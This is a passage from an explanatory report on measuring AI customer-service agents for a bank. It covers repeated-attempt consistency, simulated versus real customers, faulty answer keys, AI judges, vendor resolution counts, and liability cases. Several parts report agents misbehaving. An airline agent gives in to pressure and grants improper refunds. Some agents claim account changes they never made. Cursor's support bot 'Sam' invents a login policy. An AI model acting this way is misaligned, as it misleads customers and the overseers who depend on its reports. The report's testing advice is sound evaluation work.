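GPT-5.2 never solved 59 of the tasks when it opened the files itself. A bank that could recognise contacts like these would keep them with representatives. The 29 tasks it solved only sometimes are harder to deal with, because a bank that tried each one once would have seen some succeed and might have concluded that the agent could do them. When one attempt at a task succeeded, a second attempt succeeded only about 66% of the time (pass^2 divided by pass^1). One successful vendor demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the agent can reliably do even the task demonstrated.

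Supplying the right documents improved consistency as well as the average. With them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26 tasks on every attempt, but its results on 28 others still varied between attempts. Poor searching cannot explain this variation, because the agent had the same documents each time.

In May, Shi and colleagues described the rise in pass^4 from 9.3% to 20.6% as more than a doubling. The 9.3% came from the agent with the best pass^1 in March among those that had to search for documents. The best pass^4 in that group was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 searching by meaning. Compared with that agent, pass^4 rose by about half, and so did pass^1, from 24.7% to 37.4%. The newer agent solves more tasks, but there is little sign that it is more consistent on the tasks it can solve.

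The newest banking scores don't include pass^4, the share of tasks an agent completes on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis reports a single success rate of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, so its pass^4 could be anywhere between 7% and 51%. It would be about 28% if the model were as consistent as GPT-5.5, but that is a guess. A buyer should ask for the results of repeated attempts at each task.

### Four dimensions of reliability

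Repeating an identical task tests only part of what a bank means by reliable. Customers word things differently, systems time out, and some failures do far more damage than others. To cover these problems, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions. The six researchers, all at Princeton University, drew on the standards that engineers use for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

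Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list every request an agent will receive, and the software around it keeps changing. A bank can apply the definition more easily than most users because its policy defines many failures and its contact records show what customers ask for, although the policy and the requests both change over time.

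**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again. For outcomes, the measure is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the erratic agent with 80% on every task would score 0.36 and the predictable agent 1. Other measures compare the mix of actions in each run, the order of those actions, and how much time and money the runs used.

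An agent that fails most tasks can still score high on consistency. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, an agent that solved only 32.1% of tasks scored 0.69 for outcome consistency because it kept failing the same ones, while an agent that solved 78.5% scored 0.50. The top-ranked agent solved 83.1% and scored 0.77, so two agents less than five percentage points apart in accuracy differed widely in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier draft, and these values may predate the correction.

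**Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. It is scored as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers tested agents with failed tool calls, data in a different format, and reworded requests. They had a language model write five versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real customers use.

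**Predictability** is whether the agent's own confidence is a guide to its success. When it had finished a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The main measure is the Brier score in reversed form:

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The penalty for each task is the squared difference between the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident gets a penalty of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Two other measures help explain a poor score. Calibration is whether confidence matches the success rate, so that, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how often the agent gave a successful task higher confidence than a failed one, and guessing would score 0.5.

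**Safety**, in this narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The formula is

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

with a severity of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Skipping an identity check counts as a violation even if the caller turns out to be the real customer, because an impostor could use the same gap.

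The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, Princeton's top-ranked airline agent has a safety score of 0.99, even though it broke a rule in about one run in fifty.

### What Princeton found

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The customer service tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. The study also used GAIA, a set of 165 general questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so the remaining variation between attempts came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

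Overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline tasks are more structured, which makes steady behaviour easier.

Consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which matters at a bank, where an early step can block a later one. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

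Most models still performed well when tool calls failed or data formats changed. Rewording the request caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models and the latest ones did modestly better. A bank that tests only neatly written requests will probably overestimate its agent's reliability, so it should test with wording from its own chat logs.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude. Discrimination also improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA. On Princeton's airline ranking, discrimination scores range from 0.42 to 0.75. Even at 0.75, a failed task gets a higher confidence rating than a successful one about a quarter of the time. An agent's confidence can therefore help a bank decide which contacts to review, but is too weak to be the only trigger for escalation.

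A language model assessed safety by checking the record of each airline run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and rules the agent bent under pressure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

These results come from few tasks and a single way of connecting the models to their tools. Removing randomness from the models' word choice may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in service. GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it judged, checked for violations, so the violation counts are less certain than the success rates, which come from comparing databases.

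### Whether better models settle the matter

Reliability needs its own measurement while models are imperfect, because two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with if one is erratic and the other predictable. A model that always succeeded would not need a separate measure, since it would be perfectly consistent and could safely report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that testers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

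The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. When pass^1 is 51%, pass^4 can be anywhere from 7% to 51%, so measuring it separately adds a lot. When pass^1 is 98%, pass^4 must be between 92% and 98%, so measuring it adds little. The other dimensions still matter at that level because there are so many contacts. If the imaginary bank's agent handled all 50,000 easy contacts a month and succeeded on 98%, it would fail on 1,000. The bank would still need to know whether those failures were 1,000 wrong branch opening times or 1,000 payments to the wrong account, and whether it could predict which contacts would fail.

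### How many conversations a claim needs

A vendor may tell the bank that its agent made no serious error in 300 test conversations. That does not establish an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the result still leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n. So after 300 conversations without an error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

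| Test conversations without an error | Error rate could still be as high as | Errors a month in 50,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

A single error raises the upper limit on the true error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n. The highest-ranked agent on Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page has a compliance score of 0.99, which is about one violation in 130 runs (26 tasks, five runs each). Its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. The actual limit is higher, because runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

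The same caution applies to a single task. An agent that solves a task only 47% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing it four times in a row. A task that the agent passed four times out of four may therefore be one it solves only sometimes.

Running the same tasks more often does not make up for having too few of them. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

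variance = V/M + W/(M × n)

M is the number of tasks and n the number of attempts at each. V is how much the chance of success varies from task to task, and W is the average randomness within a task. Adding attempts per task reduces only the W part of the error, while adding tasks reduces both parts. In the paper's invented example of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

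By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2's 25.5% on τ-Banking has a standard error of about 3.6 points as an estimate for similar banking tasks, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 18% to 33%. Spending the same 388 conversations on 388 different tasks would have cut the standard error to about 2.2 points, but one attempt per task can't measure consistency. A sensible plan for the bank is to write many tasks and have the agent attempt each once to estimate the overall rate, then repeat the tasks where an error would be expensive.

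The bank will have to test again whenever the vendor changes the model, because the average success rate can rise even when the agent gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training. On 104 banking support tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The rate rose on 69 tasks, stayed the same on 7 and fell on 28. Chance is an unlikely explanation for only 46 of these changes.

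*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, gives a way to judge such a change. It labels a task as consistently solved if every run succeeded, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose label changed. Suppose the bank's new version gains 12 consistently solved tasks and loses 4. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the bank should run more tasks before concluding that the new version is better. It should also read the four lost tasks whatever the test result, because one of them may be the procedure for disputed payments.

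## Checking whether test results hold for real customers

Running more test conversations makes a score more precise, but not more accurate if the simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones or the answer key is wrong. A bigger test would then only make the bank more confident in the wrong score. After launch, a vendor's count of resolved contacts can be just as misleading.

### Simulated customers and real people

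In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent ran on GPT-4o throughout. The researchers first ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant did four tasks, and τ-bench's own program graded the conversations.

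By design, the agent averaged 50% on these tasks with simulated customers. With the American participants it averaged 45.2%, which is close, but the match was much worse at each level of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had solved three times in five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points. Some of that is probably chance, because each task's difficulty was estimated from only five runs. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Even so, a bank that relied on simulated customers to decide which contacts its agent can handle would probably misjudge some of them.

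The agent also served some groups better than others. It solved 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the 33.4% is based on only 22 people. Results for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria fell between those for the two American groups of the same age.

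Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding a question or doing only part of what the agent asked. A bank's agent has to cope with such mistakes.

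Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. When the researchers ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models in that role, the same agent scored between 67.0% and 75.9%. A vendor could gain several points by changing only the simulated customer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, built on GPT-5.2. They had 451 people and, separately, 31 language models play the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

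The likely reason is that simulated customers are too helpful. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tend to give a name, email address and order number all at once, while a real customer may just say they need help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to complain, while simulators are more likely to politely try another approach.

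Instructing a simulated customer to behave more like a person doesn't always make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like those of people, but its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. The people in their study were playing a role, and real customers with missing money may be even less patient.

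A cheaper partial remedy is to make the simulated customers less predictable. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a method that saves a conversation partway through, replaces one customer message with a different reply that pursues the same goal, and lets the conversation continue. Running six full conversations per task exposed failures in 40 airline tasks, while running two full conversations and four of these partial reruns exposed failures in 43 with slightly less computing.

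Real customers also argue. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks whose scripts tell the customer to press for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for solving tasks in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old, but a bank can run the same check on a current one by having its simulated customers press for exceptions.

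### Errors in the answer key

Over-cooperative customers raise an agent's score, while errors in the answer key more often lower it by failing agents that did the right thing. In the 24 airline tasks that Princeton HAL leaves out as faulty, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required an action the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight the customer is not allowed to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed. The highest success rate on Princeton HAL's list is 58.8% with the faulty tasks included and 83.1% without them.

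Kirgis and colleagues read the records of 13 models and found 25 faulty tasks: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks almost doubled the average pass^5, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. This method is better at finding answer keys that reject correct work than ones that accept wrong work.

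In an example from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any others. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It has made every expected change to the database, but it fails because the answer key gives the total as $1,628, which includes the cancelled trips.

Some tasks are too easy to pass. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database, as when the agent should refuse a request. The grading program therefore gives the same result to an agent that handles the contact correctly and one that does nothing. (Princeton HAL lists a different set of 24 tasks.) Many policy rules also go untested. Another paper titled *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) estimated that the airline tasks in τ³-bench pressure an agent to break only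 31% to 46% of the items in the policy.

Grading software can have faults. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions, but it doesn't restore the agent's result afterwards. The test's own program reads that result before the reset, so its scores are unaffected. But Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used separate software to grade each conversation after it had ended, and this software often compared the correct answer with itself. Once Chen corrected this, the measured success rate across 4,320 conversations fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. A bank that connects a public test to its own systems could easily make the same mistake. The bank can check quickly by running an agent that does nothing, which should fail almost every task.

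Sometimes the fault is in the policy itself. Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for τ³-bench, but according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), it changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys and left the policy's ambiguous clauses as they were. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with one permitting a workaround and the other refusing it. A bank that finds such a clause should rewrite it, because its representatives are probably interpreting it in different ways too.

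The bank will also make mistakes in its own tasks. Reviewers had to correct 101 of the 580 tasks, about one in six, in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional simulated customers. They also had a person complete some of the tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that they could be solved. The bank can ask an experienced representative to do this.

### Disagreement between AI judges

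Many tests use a language model to judge the parts of an agent's work that a comparison of databases misses. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They work at Dialpad, which sells phone and customer support software.

The researchers based the tasks on about 350,000 real transcripts from 30 companies in ten industries. They used a language model to extract the steps that representatives had taken, then grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows. Automatic filtering and a check by experts reduced these to 80. The researchers generated 1,800 scenarios from those and kept 500. Seventeen models played the agent, with simulated versions of 281 tools that Dialpad's systems use.

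A program first checked that the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Five AI judges then graded each conversation. To pass, the agent had to reach a proper outcome, which could be a justified transfer or refusal. It also had to follow the workflow, stay within its limits and never claim to have done something it hadn't.

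GPT-5.4, the best model, passed 90.6% of the program's rule-based checks but only 45.0% of the judges' checks on average. Ministral 8B, a small open model, passed 86.8% of the program's checks and 10.8% of the judges'. An agent can call all the right tools and still handle the customer badly, so its pass rate on rule-based checks is weak evidence of how often it resolves customers' problems.

The judges also differed. GPT-5.5 passed 33.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations, while Gemma 4 passed 58.6% of the same conversations. If the imaginary bank applied those rates to its 50,000 hard contacts a month, it would predict 16,900 successes using GPT-5.5's rate and 29,300 using Gemma 4's.

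On average, two judges agreed on 84.2% of conversations. That sounds high, but most conversations failed, so judges who gave out verdicts at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judges' average kappa was 0.524, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Since they agreed 84.2% of the time, this implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

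All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 ahead of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An AI judge can therefore help a bank choose between two agents, but its pass rate is a poor predictor of how many contacts the agent will resolve. No people graded the conversations, so there is no way to tell which judge was most accurate.

The 45% is also a poor guide to what current agents can do. Laskar and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.4 and limited the models' reasoning to a minimum, which probably lowered the scores. But they also removed the hardest scenarios by keeping only those that GPT-5.5 could complete.

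When researchers have compared AI judges with human ones, the AI judges have done better at grading objective criteria than at grading how an agent handles emotion. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) studied an agent that sorts urgent contacts in a regulated business. Automatic grades matched human ones 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. A bank could use an AI judge to check whether the agent verified a customer's identity, and have people judge how the agent treated someone who had just lost their savings.

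Customers also judge conversations differently from the grading program. In Zhou and colleagues' study, of the conversations that the program failed, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because some answer keys contain errors and a customer will be pleased to receive a refund that the policy forbids.

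### How vendors count a resolution

Live conversations have no answer key, so vendors infer from the customer's behaviour whether the agent solved the problem, and they usually treat silence as a sign that it did. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a company can have the agent collect information before it hands over a customer who has asked for a person. If the customer gives up at that point, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. It does not count a conversation as resolved when the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, because the question is not an answer.

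Zendesk, another large vendor, adds a check by a language model. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation with its standard chat agent counts as resolved after 72 hours without activity if the model rates the agent's reply as relevant. For the advanced version, the model must find that the agent satisfactorily solved the problem, but by default it checks this two hours after the customer's first message. The model reads only the text of the conversation, so it cannot detect that a promised refund never arrived.

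When a customer tries again through another channel, the count of resolved cases usually doesn't change. Zendesk treats visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. Fullview, a smaller vendor, tells its customers that a later call, email or new chat does not undo an assumed resolution, and says that this is standard in the industry. In August 2026, a user of Intercom's forum asked whether anyone tracks if customers come back on a different channel, having found no discussion of it.

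### Auditing the count

Suppose the imaginary bank's agent marks 30,000 easy contacts a month as resolved. The bank can check that figure in several ways, and each catches errors that the others miss.

**Repeat contacts.** The bank should look for any further contact about the same problem within seven days, through any channel, matching records by customer instead of by conversation. It should compare the agent's rate with the representatives' rate on similar problems, because repeat contacts can also be common when people provide the service. At Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, 43% of service chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and representatives handled almost all of those chats. If 12% of the agent's customers come back, compared with 8% of the representatives' customers, the extra 4 percentage points amount to about 1,200 contacts a month.

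If reviewers read 300 resolved contacts chosen at random and find 30 wrong closures, the rate is about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 13%, or 2,000 to 4,000 wrong closures a month. The reviewers need the account records as well as the conversations, because an AI agent sometimes reports a change that it never made. It helps to sample customers who simply left separately from those who confirmed that their problem was solved. The bank can also phone some of the customers who left, which is the only way to learn about people who gave up and never came back.

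**Reversed transactions.** When representatives correct the agent's work, they leave a record, such as a cancelled refund, a reopened dispute or a fee paid back. Counting these records for a month or two after the original contact reveals mistakes that customers were slow to notice. Customers rarely report mistakes in their favour, so the bank should also check a sample of refunds against its policy.

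To compare the agent with representatives, the bank can send a random 5% of its easy contacts, 2,500 a month, straight to representatives, which costs $10,000 in their time. It should then compare returns, corrections and satisfaction in the two groups. Every contact must stay in the group it started in, even if the agent later escalates it. Otherwise the contacts the agent couldn't finish would count against the representatives, and the agent would look better than it is.

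### Field comparisons with representatives

The best evidence of this kind comes from a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Alibaba, analyses the results. The data cover 647 representatives and 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the AI agent started. In the experiment, 302 representatives supervised the agent on standard problems and handled everything else themselves, while the other 345 worked without it. Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent.

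On those chats, the AI agent cut the average duration by 16.8%. The share of customers who came back within seven days did not change measurably, which suggests that the agent solved problems about as often as the representatives did. Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, but the share was similar in both groups.

The representatives who had the AI agent also did slightly better on the chats they still handled themselves. Those chats were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because the representatives switched between conversations less often. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2%, with no measurable change in ratings or returns.

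The AI agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. Representatives took over the rest, either on their own initiative or because monitoring software had detected a problem. To evaluate each kind of chat, Wang and colleagues paired the agent's chats with similar ones that representatives had handled from start to finish.

| How the AI agent's chat ended | Share | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
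|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software escalated a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Representative stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software escalated an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Chats with upset customers went worst on every measure. The software tended to escalate them late, after the customer's frustration had built up. The representatives then replied more slowly and wrote less than in other escalated chats, perhaps because they thought it was too late to rescue the conversation. Stepping in earlier seems to help, but this part of the evidence is weaker than the main results because chats were not randomly assigned to these outcomes.

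Even the chats that the agent finished alone got much lower ratings, although customers came back no more often. Wang and colleagues think the ratings were probably lower because of how the agent communicated. Models have improved a lot since August 2024, so a current agent might do better on both counts. The experiment also provides little evidence about hard contacts such as disputed payments, since Alibaba gave its agent only the routine ones.

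Vendors report more favourable results. Compare the Cloud's *Customers Rate AI Support Higher When They Don't Know It's AI* reports a claim by the vendor Gradient Labs that its AI agents get higher satisfaction ratings than human teams, based on data from more than 32 million users. This comparison is fair only if both groups handled the same kinds of contacts. In most companies they don't, because the AI agent gets the simple requests and representatives get the ones that have already gone wrong.

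More independent evidence may come soon. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* describes three registered experiments, planned to run until the end of October 2026, in which hired students bring the same kinds of problem to an AI agent and to human workers. This makes the AI and human results comparable, but students playing customers have no money at stake.

### Customer surveys

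Surveys suggest that many people try to avoid AI agents. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reported on a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents. More than half said they had tried to get around an automated system. Only 13.6% trusted an AI to handle a complex request, and 30.4% had no trust in it. The most common complaint was a bot that doesn't understand the customer, which 25.9% ranked as their biggest annoyance, ahead of long waits at 22.8%.

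About 85% also said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa has an interest in that answer, since it sells what it presents as a better kind of system, and respondents were only predicting their own behavior. On Taobao, customers rated the AI agent lower than the representatives even though they came back no more often, so solving the problem may not be enough to satisfy them. A bank will learn more by recording how many of its own customers ask for a person and how early in the conversation they ask.

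## What has gone wrong in service and who was held liable

When an AI agent gives a customer a wrong answer, the customer bears any resulting loss unless the company compensates them. The best-known dispute over such a loss involved about $880.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket date. But a link in the reply led to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

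Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out (all amounts are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back. Moffatt had also phoned a representative, who said the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a late claim was possible. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon.

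Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. The customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had shown all five.

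Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its fares, but never produced a copy, so the tribunal did not decide whether a contract term could have protected it.

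Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. If the tribunal had accepted this, the airline would not have been liable for what its human staff told customers either. Rivers summed up the argument as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Many retellings present his summary as the airline's own claim.

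The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low, because the fares and taxes listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36 paid and $969.48 due, a difference of $670.88, but the tribunal gave the totals as $1,630.36 and $979.48.

The decision is a weak precedent. As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the wrong rule may have come from an older scripted program rather than a language model.

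### An invented login rule at Cursor

In April 2025, Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, began logging users out when they switched between devices. Its support software, an AI system that signed its emails "Sam", told users who asked why that the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy, which did not exist. One such email, quoted by eWeek, described a limit of one device per subscription as a security feature.

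A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and others reported cancelling their subscriptions. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports a wave of cancellations but gives no number. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, which develops Cursor, apologised and said that customers could use as many machines as they liked. He said the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he also said that the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails.

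The invented rule was plausible because it explained a real fault. It may also have delayed the repair, since customers who believe a fault is company policy have no reason to keep reporting it. If a bank wrongly closes a customer's case, a fault can go unnoticed in the same way.

Nobody appears to have taken Cursor to court, but a customer who bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would have had a claim much like Moffatt's. Anysphere continued to use AI for support. In December 2025, Truell said an AI help desk handled 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

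### Instagram accounts opened to strangers

Unlike a wrong answer, which harms customers only if they act on it, a wrong tool call can do harm immediately. Meta ran an AI-assisted support tool that could email password reset links to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, strangers used it to get reset links for other people's accounts, because the system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

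The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, an average of about 460 a day. That is probably an upper limit, because Meta says some of the people who reset passwords this way may have been the accounts' real owners. The strangers could have read private messages and seen dates of birth and contact details.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding links that day. It required affected users to verify their identity and choose new passwords, but offered them no identity theft protection.

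Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool itself worked as intended and that the error was in a separate piece of code. Whether or not that is true, people lost control of their accounts. Simulated customers who only ask for help with their own accounts would never have exposed the fault, so a bank also needs to test with simulated impostors.

Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which went to affected users, does not mention AI. It blames a bug in the account recovery system.

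### Customers who could not get help

Customers who cannot get through to anyone rarely get a ruling or a refund. Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that Cursor kept showing her an error message telling her to try again in a few minutes. She contacted support several times and got the same canned reply, which she thought AI had probably written. The problem never went away, so she stopped using the product. Cursor could still have counted her contacts as successes in a containment report.

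Before Meta introduced its AI support tool, a coalition of 41 attorneys general had already written to the company about scammers taking over users' accounts. Users who had struggled to get help from Meta were turning to the attorneys general instead, according to *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, a page from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

### Concessions to insistent customers

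A customer can also talk an agent into something the policy forbids. In airline tests by Kirgis and colleagues, one model gave in to pressure far more often than another with a similar score.

It is less clear who bears the loss in such a case than in Moffatt's. Moffatt relied on the chatbot in good faith and had no reason to doubt it. A customer who knew the rule and kept asking until the agent agreed would find it much harder to show reasonable reliance. A customer who simply asked three times and got a yes is somewhere in between.

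What an agent can do may matter more in practice than the law. Air Canada's chatbot could give information but not issue refunds, so the airline kept the money and Moffatt had to bring a claim to get it. If an agent can issue refunds itself, a customer who gets one by mistake already has the money, and the company has to decide whether to ask for it back. Pursuing a customer for a small amount will usually cost more than writing off the loss.

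### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The most prominent recent ruling on AI statements concerns a search engine, not customer service, and the companies harmed were not asking for help. It involved Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes above the search results. Two Munich publishing companies said that in January 2026, searches for one of their names plus the German word for "scam" produced summaries linking them to fraud and subscription traps. They said the summaries had confused them with unrelated businesses.

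The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form. The publishers said a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument in its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026). It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protection that European law gives to companies hosting other people's material. The court banned most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. It awarded no damages because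 the publishers had asked only for an interim injunction.

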